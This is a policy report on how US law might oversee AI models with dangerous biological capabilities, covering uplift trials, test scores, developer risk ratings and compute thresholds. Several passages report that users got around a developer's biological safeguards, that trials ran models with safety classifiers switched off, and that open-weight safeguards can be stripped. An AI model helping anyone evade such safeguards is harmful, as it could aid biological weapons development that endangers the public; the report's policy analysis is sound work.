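# Laws to oversee the development and release of AI models with dangerous biological capabilities

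## The models, the danger and the law as it stands

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can answer expert questions about viruses, and others can design proteins or stretches of DNA. Biologists use them to search for drugs and plan experiments. The same abilities might help someone make a biological weapon or make an existing pathogen more dangerous. Legislators have begun to ask what the law should require of people who build and release these models.

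US law requires very little so far. No federal statute gives the government broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (updated November 2026). Several US states and the European Union have passed their own laws.

### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and images and can answer questions on almost any subject, including biology. Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. They can predict the shape a protein will fold into, for example, or design a new sequence meant to do a particular job. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Evo 2, which learned from 9 trillion nucleotides,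 the chemical letters of DNA and RNA.

The main worry about general-purpose models is that they could let more people attempt a biological attack. Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee that these models have broader biological knowledge than any individual human (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). Some also outscore expert virologists on a test of practical virology. A person with little training could use that knowledge for steps that used to require an expert.

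Biological AI models are mostly tools for experts. The worry is that they could help a skilled user make something worse than was possible before, such as a virus that escapes vaccine immunity. People in the field call this raising the ceiling of harm. Pannu was describing what stronger models might allow, and told the subcommittee that current ones have significant performance limits.

Whether language models or biological design tools are the greater worry depends partly on who might use them. A state weapons program has expert teams and unpublished science, so a chatbot adds little to what it knows, though a good design tool might add a lot. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a judgement from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that groups with some scientific background, but not frontier expertise, stand to gain most in the near term, chiefly from language models. They also argue that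 defenders have long benefited because the states most able to make biological weapons have largely chosen not to, while the groups that wanted them have usually lacked the skill. General-purpose models could make that lack of skill less of a barrier.

The two kinds of model are also starting to be used together. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, can run specialist software for a user, and Pannu warned that they are making biological AI models more accessible to non-experts. A law that requires each kind of model to be tested only separately could miss what a novice can do with both.

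### Dual use, uplift and open weights

A technology is dual-use when the same ability serves both helpful and harmful ends. In gene therapy, for example, doctors can use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, and a biological AI model can help design a better carrier. Pannu worries that the same model might help design a more harmful virus. A ban on the general ability would block the therapy too, so most proposals target narrow capabilities or particular users.

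Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with only other resources, such as the internet. Suppose ten yeast cultures die, and a student with textbooks and a search engine can work out why in two cases, or in six with a model's help. The uplift is four cases in ten. If the student would have found every answer online anyway, there is no uplift, however good the model's answers are. Measuring uplift therefore requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, rather than only testing the model. The result also depends on people's expertise, since a model may help a specialist but not a beginner, or the reverse. Studies of biological uplift have so far given mixed results, though Sherwood-Randall and colleagues interpret the trend since 2024 as upward.

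A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. A plant scientist can download Evo 2, adapt it to crop genes and run it in her own laboratory without asking anyone. The developer cannot see what she does with it or get the copy back. Users can also remove any safeguards the developer built in. Legal controls on an open model therefore have to apply before its release to be useful.

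Academic custom strongly favours openness, because other scientists want to check and build on published work. When Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structures of biological molecules, scientific leaders objected in an open letter. The company released the code and weights within six months, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recount. They also cite an early 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only about 3 percent of biological AI models had any safeguards.

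### From idea to harm

An attacker would need knowledge, then a design or a choice of agent, then materials, then laboratory work to produce and check the agent, and finally a way to release it. AI models are most directly relevant to knowledge and design. They produce text or sequences, which someone still has to turn into something physical, a step that Pannu calls the digital-to-physical barrier. The Congressional Research Service is more sceptical, saying that a design from an AI model may not work and that nobody can know its practical value until somebody has made and tested it.

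A law could act at seven points along the way.

| Where the law acts | Who carries the duty | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Institutions that produce or store sensitive datasets | Limits on who may obtain them |
| Training | The developer | Notice to the government; security for the weights |
| Testing | The developer or an outside tester | Checks for dangerous capabilities |
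| Release of the model | The developer | Conditions, delay or refusal |
| Use | The company that runs the model | Identity checks, monitoring, refusal of dangerous requests |
| DNA orders | Synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines | Checks on customers and on the sequences they order |
| Laboratories | Research institutions and laboratories for hire | Registration, inspection, safety rules |

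Rules on DNA orders and laboratories apply whether or not a person used AI, while rules on models help only if the attacker needed a model and its safeguards hold. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, these users were working scientists, and the company did not claim they meant harm.

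Two past cases suggest different priorities for preventing biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, tried several times to make biological weapons. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say it failed because of specific gaps in knowledge that current AI could plausibly have filled. If they are right, controls on models matter a great deal, but their claim can't be tested. They attribute the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected seventeen others, to an insider who had access to a laboratory and needed no advanced design tools, and laboratory security does more to stop someone like that than any rule about AI.

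The physical barriers are changing. Desktop machines now let users make DNA without ordering it from an outside company. Contract laboratories will run experiments for a client, and "cloud labs" aim to have robots run them on instructions sent over the internet. Each of these lets customers buy skill or equipment they lack. Laboratory work may therefore get easier, which would weaken a bill that relies on its difficulty.

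### The law in force

The main enforceable biosecurity law in the United States is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. It governs the possession, use and transfer of 63 listed agents and toxins, including those that cause anthrax and smallpox, according to the program's *About Us* page. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, accept announced or unannounced inspections, and report any theft, loss or release. Everyone who works with the agents must first pass an FBI security assessment. In 2024 the program had 230 registered institutions and carried out 196 inspections.

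Breaking the rules can bring civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. A person who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration faces up to five years in prison, and the maximum is ten years for someone the law bars from access altogether.

Congress built this system in response to incidents. In 1995 a microbiologist obtained three vials of plague bacteria by misrepresenting why he wanted them, and he was convicted of mail and wire fraud. A 1996 act created the list and put controls on transfers, and Congress extended the controls in 2001 and 2002, after the anthrax letters. The program reports no confirmed theft from a registered institution since 2003, and no deaths among laboratory workers. That is a good record, but it leaves out near misses. According to Sherwood-Randall and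 colleagues, safety failures at the CDC itself exposed dozens of its employees to live anthrax in 2014.

The program covers only the agents on its list, which limits its use against the risks from AI models. It does not regulate who holds the virus that causes COVID-19, because that virus is not on the list, although its relative SARS-CoV is. A new agent designed with a model's help could also fall outside the program, since the list includes only known agents. The program also regulates biological material, not AI models, so it places no duty on the developer of a model that could help someone produce such material.

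The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop or possess any biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so. A company that publishes a dangerous model in the hope of curing disease lacks the intent needed for this offence, and the statute does not require it to test the model first.

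### What a statute adds, and what it costs

Companies and the White House have filled some of the gap with voluntary measures. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Developers can also share their safety results with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, though Pannu told Congress that no federal law requires them to. Voluntary commitments can be detailed and take effect quickly, but they bind only the companies that make them, and only for as long as those companies choose.

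Executive policy has more force, but an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House order behind the 2026 federal policies on risky research and DNA orders, works mainly through the terms of research grants. An institution that breaks those terms can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. This is a serious threat to a university, but it does not affect a private AI developer that takes no such grants. The order calls for officials to draft a legislative proposal wherever they lack the authority to deal with research that has no federal funding.

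Executive orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how George W. Bush revoked one of Bill Clinton's orders in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed Bush's order in 2009. The 2025 order similarly directed officials to revise or replace two biosecurity policies that dated only from 2024.

A statute can bind every developer, including those that have signed no agreement and take no public money. It can give an agency the power to inspect and punish, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. It can also keep companies that take precautions from losing business to rivals that don't. Pannu made this argument about DNA synthesis, where companies that pay to screen their orders risk losing customers to those that do not. The same argument applies to AI developers that delay a release for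 testing.

The drawback is that updates are slow. The select agent law requires a review of the list every two years. For one such review, the Agriculture Department's inspection service (APHIS) asked for comments in March 2020, proposed changes in January 2024 and published the final rule that December (*Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*, 2024). The changes took effect in January 2025, almost five years after the process began. They removed five agents from the list and moved Nipah virus, which was already on it, into the top tier, where extra requirements apply. Three of the removed agents were bacteria that cause brucellosis, a livestock disease. Commenters had complained that the controls were holding back vaccine research, and the agency agreed that they were a burden. A slow law can therefore do harm by keeping a restriction too long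 as well as by adding one too late. AI capabilities can change much faster than this. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that OpenAI's rating of its models' biological capability rose from "medium" to "high" within six months, and Pannu wants CAISI to revisit its list of worrying capabilities at least that often.

The executive branch can also be slow. The 2025 order gave officials 90 days to replace the policy on DNA synthesis, but the White House released the new policy on November 5, 2026, about fifteen months late.

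A federal law may also stop the states from acting, which lawyers call preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a federal proposal to do this for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Congress already has bills to consider, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, take control in January. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. AP found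 no clear consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law.

Anyone drafting such a law must first judge how strong the evidence of danger is, then choose which models to cover. The next decisions are which tests to require before release, who may block a release, and what limits, if any, to place on weights, users and training data. The drafter must also decide how much to leave to laboratory and DNA-synthesis law, what penalties are needed to enforce the duties, and how the law should change as the evidence changes.

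## What the evidence shows about biological capability

Claims that AI models make biological weapons easier to build rest on tests of how well models answer questions and on studies of uplift, meaning how much models help people with written and computer tasks or hands-on laboratory experiments. So far, models have done very well on tests and have helped people a good deal with computer tasks. In the one sizeable laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, they made little measurable difference. Real-world risk also depends on whether anyone wants to attack, can get the materials and can escape notice.

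### The first studies

In a red-team study published in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND asked 36 participants, in teams of three, to play attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts then scored how workable the plans were. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Even the plans made with a model had major flaws. The models dated from 2023 and kept their public safeguards, so some teams lost time to refusals. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a stronger model could do with its safeguards removed.

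OpenAI ran a larger test of GPT-4 around the same time, with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic later got a stronger result from a much smaller trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and says that it contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.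 In July 2025 the institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it tracked, so it evidently left out OpenAI's older GPT-4 study.

All of these studies graded plans and answers, and nobody had to make anything.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for manual and visual skills that people learn by practice and rarely write down, such as seeing at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy. A chatbot might teach such skills poorly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

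Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

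The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. Together they model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who could use language models (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6 percent).

The models looked somewhat more useful on single tasks. Among people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. Chance would produce a gap that large about six times in a hundred, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent. But that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, which can create differences between groups that were alike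 at the start. A larger share of the group with models also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The participants' chat logs help explain why this progress rarely led to a finished result. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that a novice can't easily notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users.

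The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA task, and let participants do the tasks separately without joining them into one project. It was harder in others, because participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue past eight weeks. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen outside them.

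Other hands-on laboratory studies are rare, and Hong and colleagues describe them as very small, short or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never done laboratory work were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless test molecule. The results tended to favour the people with AI, but ten participants are too few for the results to be conclusive. The study also set a demanding standard for "real uplift". The AI has to bring a beginner to the point of doing the work competently, and helping them get further before failing does not count.

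### What the null result excludes

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would finish the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The actual rates were far lower, which made a difference between the groups much harder to detect.

A standard formula shows how much harder. Call the success rate without models p₁ and the rate with models p₂. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly:

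n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.84 sets the 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call power. If the models doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, n would be 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people per group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. This replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and lowers the requirement to about 250 people per group. The trial had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other.

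| True effect of the models | Success rate with models | People per group, two-sided test | People per group, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | 1,090 | 860 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 320 | 250 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 100 | 80 |
| 4 times | 26.4% | 50 | 40 |

A trial of this size could therefore usually detect a tripling but would often miss a doubling. Hong and colleagues reach much the same answer, estimating that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if the models doubled the odds of success and a 73 percent chance if they tripled them.

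In the trial, the observed success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three-quarters or raised it to about 2.6 times the rate without them. A fourfold increase is very hard to reconcile with the data, as is the 40 percent success rate with models that the planners had assumed.

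The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit. They ran this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the test they had planned. Still, a modest benefit is a better guess than none. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, similarly concludes that a large effect is unlikely but that there are signs of a small one.

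The result surprised both experts and skilled forecasters. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12 percent success without models and 27 percent with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Legislators who hear confident testimony about what novices can do in a laboratory therefore have some reason to ask what data supports it.

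A trial able to detect a doubling would need around 500 to 640 people. METR says the existing trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### Computer tasks and test scores

Models help novices far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave people without a biology background difficult questions and design problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and some programming skill, typically did one coding task each, with or without models.

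Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. The reported figure of 4.16 times is higher because it appears to be an odds ratio, which makes the change in accuracy look larger. The interval around that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

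The gain disappeared on one long virology task, where people with models scored 0.53 and people without scored 0.58. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that models help most with finding the right source, so a person who already has it gains less. If they are right, measured uplift will depend heavily on what a study gives the comparison group.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same kinds of model. The novices overrode good answers or asked poor questions. With practice, they may come closer to the models' scores even if the models stop improving.

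Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards barely slowed anyone. The figure may not fully support that conclusion, because some questions may never have triggered a safeguard and some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them. Two other weaknesses of the study are that participants knew which condition they were in and that a few found test questions posted online.

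The best-known test of the models themselves is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1 percent. METR identifies that model as OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, and says it outscored 94 percent of the experts.

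Participants in Hong's study had access to o3, a model that can outscore nearly every virologist on troubleshooting questions, yet most novices who used it still failed in the laboratory. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice often doesn't know which details of a failed experiment matter.

Test scores remain useful for tracking change, because testers can run the same questions on each new model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several biology tests into one score, which has risen across successive generations of models. SecureBio has a stake in this trend because it is arguing for more government testing, and some of its staff worked on Zhang's study. It also notes that some newer models score lower than older ones because they refuse more questions, so a falling score may reflect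 stricter safeguards rather than weaker ability.

Tests could once easily rule out danger, because a model that knew less than a biologist was unlikely to help a novice much. METR argues that this no longer works now that models outscore experts on most of the tests. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but few current models score low enough for the tests to show that they are safe.

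### How developers rate their own models

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological capability into two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's "High" rating roughly corresponds to CB-1.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. In September Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 the same way, with some uncertainty, and limited direct access to vetted users.

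The CB-1 rating is hard to reconcile with the laboratory trial, where models barely changed the completion rate. Mythos 5 may be better than most of the models in the trial, which are about a year older. Developers also apply these ratings as a precaution when they can no longer rule an ability out. A rating of CB-1 or High is a good reason for a company to add safeguards, but it does not establish that beginners with the model can complete the laboratory work.

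The evidence on how much AI models help experts comes mostly from written work. Anthropic ran trials of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for virology work or for a catastrophic biological scenario. Experts with a model earned 64% of the available marks, while those with only the internet earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable. RAND and OpenAI found no clear effect with 2023 models, so the evidence from written work has shifted towards models helping experts, but the rate of change can't be measured precisely because the studies used different tasks.

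Outsiders have trouble checking the decisions about CB-2, and the company making them has a commercial interest in the outcome. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, observed that the decision relies on the model's failures in exercises with human experts. Those exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, the choice of experts could change the result.

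OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard DNA-copying procedure 79 times more efficient. This is laboratory evidence that a model can improve a method, but it comes from the model's developer and does not measure uplift.

### Biological AI models

Evidence on biological AI models consists mainly of demonstrations by skilled laboratories. In the most striking one, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, using a small, well-studied phage as a guide. Sixteen of the designs they built and tested worked, and these differed substantially from known phages, according to Chan and colleagues. Earlier models had designed single proteins. One of them, ESM3, produced a working fluorescent protein that shared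 only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known example.

The phage work shows that a model can write the whole genome of a simple virus, but not that it could do so for a virus that infects people. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then shown in the laboratory that it worked. Such a pathogen would need to combine several difficult traits that novelty alone does not provide, such as the ability to multiply in human cells, spread between people and evade immunity.

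Evo 2's sequences often fail to reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. Later work found that it could produce working phage genomes only when they were similar to known ones. The model is therefore unlikely to design an entirely new kind of virus for now, but the finding is less reassuring about variants of existing viruses, which may still be dangerous.

In March 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that AI tools could design simple structures such as toxins but not a new virus. The phage genomes, which came later that year, brought AI tools closer to designing one. They do not overturn the judgement, because the researchers started from a natural template and chose an easy target.

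RAND's Global Risk Index counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. It found no link between how open a tool was and how easily someone could misuse it, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier tools.

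The index rates tools by what they might do. None of the trials described above measured how much a biological AI model helps a skilled team in a laboratory, which is the main worry about these models. METR expects such studies to be much harder to run than the novice trial, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define. A successful trial could also produce a dangerous result. Legislators therefore have to make decisions about biological AI models without the kind of evidence that exists for chatbots.

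### Laboratory skill and real-world risk

Sceptics such as Peppin and colleagues argue that the debate relies too heavily on speculation. Their review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), found much of the research on language models and biological tools immature or opaque about its methods, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The larger studies since then have partly answered the complaint about methods. The sceptics' best evidence about novices is the laboratory trial, which tested their central claim that practical skill is the real barrier and found that models did little to lower it.

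The trial also contains evidence that, for some people in a well-equipped laboratory, the skill barrier was already lower than many had assumed. More than half of the internet group grew human cells without any AI, though experts had expected this to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Five people in that group completed all three core tasks, having started with almost no experience, while the other 71 did not.

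Some researchers think sceptics exaggerate the barrier that tacit knowledge poses. According to an analysis done after the trial and described by Chan and colleagues, current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. However, this claim concerns only what the models write, and Hong's participants often had good guidance on growing cells but still failed at later stages.

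Automation could matter more than better advice. In one demonstration that Chan and colleagues cite, a robot directed by AI grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In another, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that led a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments. Junior researchers have also edited genes successfully with an AI agent that planned the work. None of these studies involved an untrained person working alone, and someone still had to own and maintain the robots. But they weaken the assumption that a user must master every technique, and the 2025 trial did not test whether automation could replace some of that skill.

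Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not lead directly to attacks. Most people who could make a pathogen have no wish to, and an attacker would still have to complete the other steps of an attack and avoid discovery. But a single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could cause enormous harm, so even a small increase in a low probability may justify a law.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median among those who answered both surveys fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the trial's result. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat with newer models, in which 25 percent of the model group completed the core tasks and 5 percent of the internet group did. Given that result, their median estimate of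 the outbreak risk was 0.7 percent, a little more than double the original 0.3 percent. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

These numbers are the opinions of a group that had just misjudged the trial. In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak risk estimates ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, so even fairly typical forecasters differed by up to a factor of 200.

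## Choosing which models a law covers

RAND counted more than a thousand AI tools for biology, but Pannu told Congress that only a narrow set of advanced biological AI models currently warrants oversight. A bill covering every tool would burden university laboratories for little gain. Limiting the bill to the very largest AI models would exclude almost all biological ones. Drafters have five main ways to define which models a law covers.

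| Basis for coverage | What a regulator can check before training | How a developer could fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned model size, amount of data, computing contracts | Train a smaller or more efficient model, or adapt an existing one |
| Biological training data | The list of datasets | Mix in other data, or use a type of data the law does not name |
| Capabilities | The developer's stated aims, and results from earlier models | Make no claims and run no tests |
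| Developer's size or revenue | Accounts and tax filings | Build the model in a university, nonprofit or start-up |
| Intended use | Grant applications, licences, marketing | Describe the model as a research tool |

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to measure. The usual estimate is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights. A token is one unit of training data, which for Evo 2 is a single nucleotide. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights.

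Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. This figure is approximate because Evo 2's design differs from that of a standard language model, but only a large error would change whether the model falls above or below the main legal thresholds.

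The lowest of those thresholds came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. Both thresholds were to apply only until the department wrote its own definition. The new administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*).

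EU law already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would set the threshold at 10^26, and California's 2025 law on frontier models is generally understood to use the same figure.

Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the old biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2 percent of 10^26 operations. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* called Evo 2 the largest AI model in biology when the institute released it. If that was right, a law with a single threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered no biological AI model at the time.

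A single threshold of 10^23 training operations would cover too many models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models of all kinds above it, and possibly 126 more, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A threshold that low makes sense only for models that are also connected to biology.

Even a special line for biology misses a good deal.

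| Model | Training operations | Above 10^23? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Open |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | about 10^24 | Yes | Closed |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^23 | On the line | Open |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | about 6.5 × 10^21 | No | Open |
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10^20 | No | Open |

The smaller Evo 2 model comes out at 1.008 × 10^23, so whether the law covered it would depend on how the regulator told developers to count and round.

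Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version of ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. That version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. With the 771 billion tokens that they report for the training data, the usual formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 operations, and the developers would have had to run through the data about 165 times to reach the higher figure. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which users can reach only through the company's servers. The 10^23 line would therefore cover the largest version but not the smallest, which the company can no longer control.

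RoseTTAFold, an open-source tool that predicts protein structures, is smaller still. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it would cost about $10,000 to train. The paper argues that compute limits suit frontier language models, which need thousands of advanced chips that few companies can afford, but not biological tools that a single laboratory can train.

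Training compute also leaves out work done after a model's initial training. Brixi and colleagues improved Evo 2's designs by having the model generate many candidates and using other software to steer the search, which takes computing power when the model is used. A user can also train an existing model further on new data. Under EU guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the original compute. This spares a plant scientist who adapts a model to crop genes from a provider's responsibilities, but a small amount of well-chosen data can change what a model is good at using far less than a third of the original compute.

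### Biological training data

Training compute measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model learned. A law based on a compute threshold would therefore treat Evo 2 the same as a model trained with the same amount of compute on every known human virus. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. When they tested whether the model could predict how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans, they found no correlation between its predictions and the measured effects.

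The developers of ESM3 made a more direct comparison by training one version of the model with sequences related to worrying viral proteins and another without them. The second version did worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins and roughly as well on other proteins, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). This suggests that the content of training data predicts at least some dangerous capabilities better than its quantity does.

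A regulator can ask for a list of datasets before training starts, but the list is hard to check. For this reason, the Johns Hopkins center asked the government to develop tools that could detect highly sensitive biological data in a training set. (The later discussion of data controls covers which data counts as sensitive.) Even if a developer leaves such data out, someone with the model's weights may train it further on data that the developer excluded.

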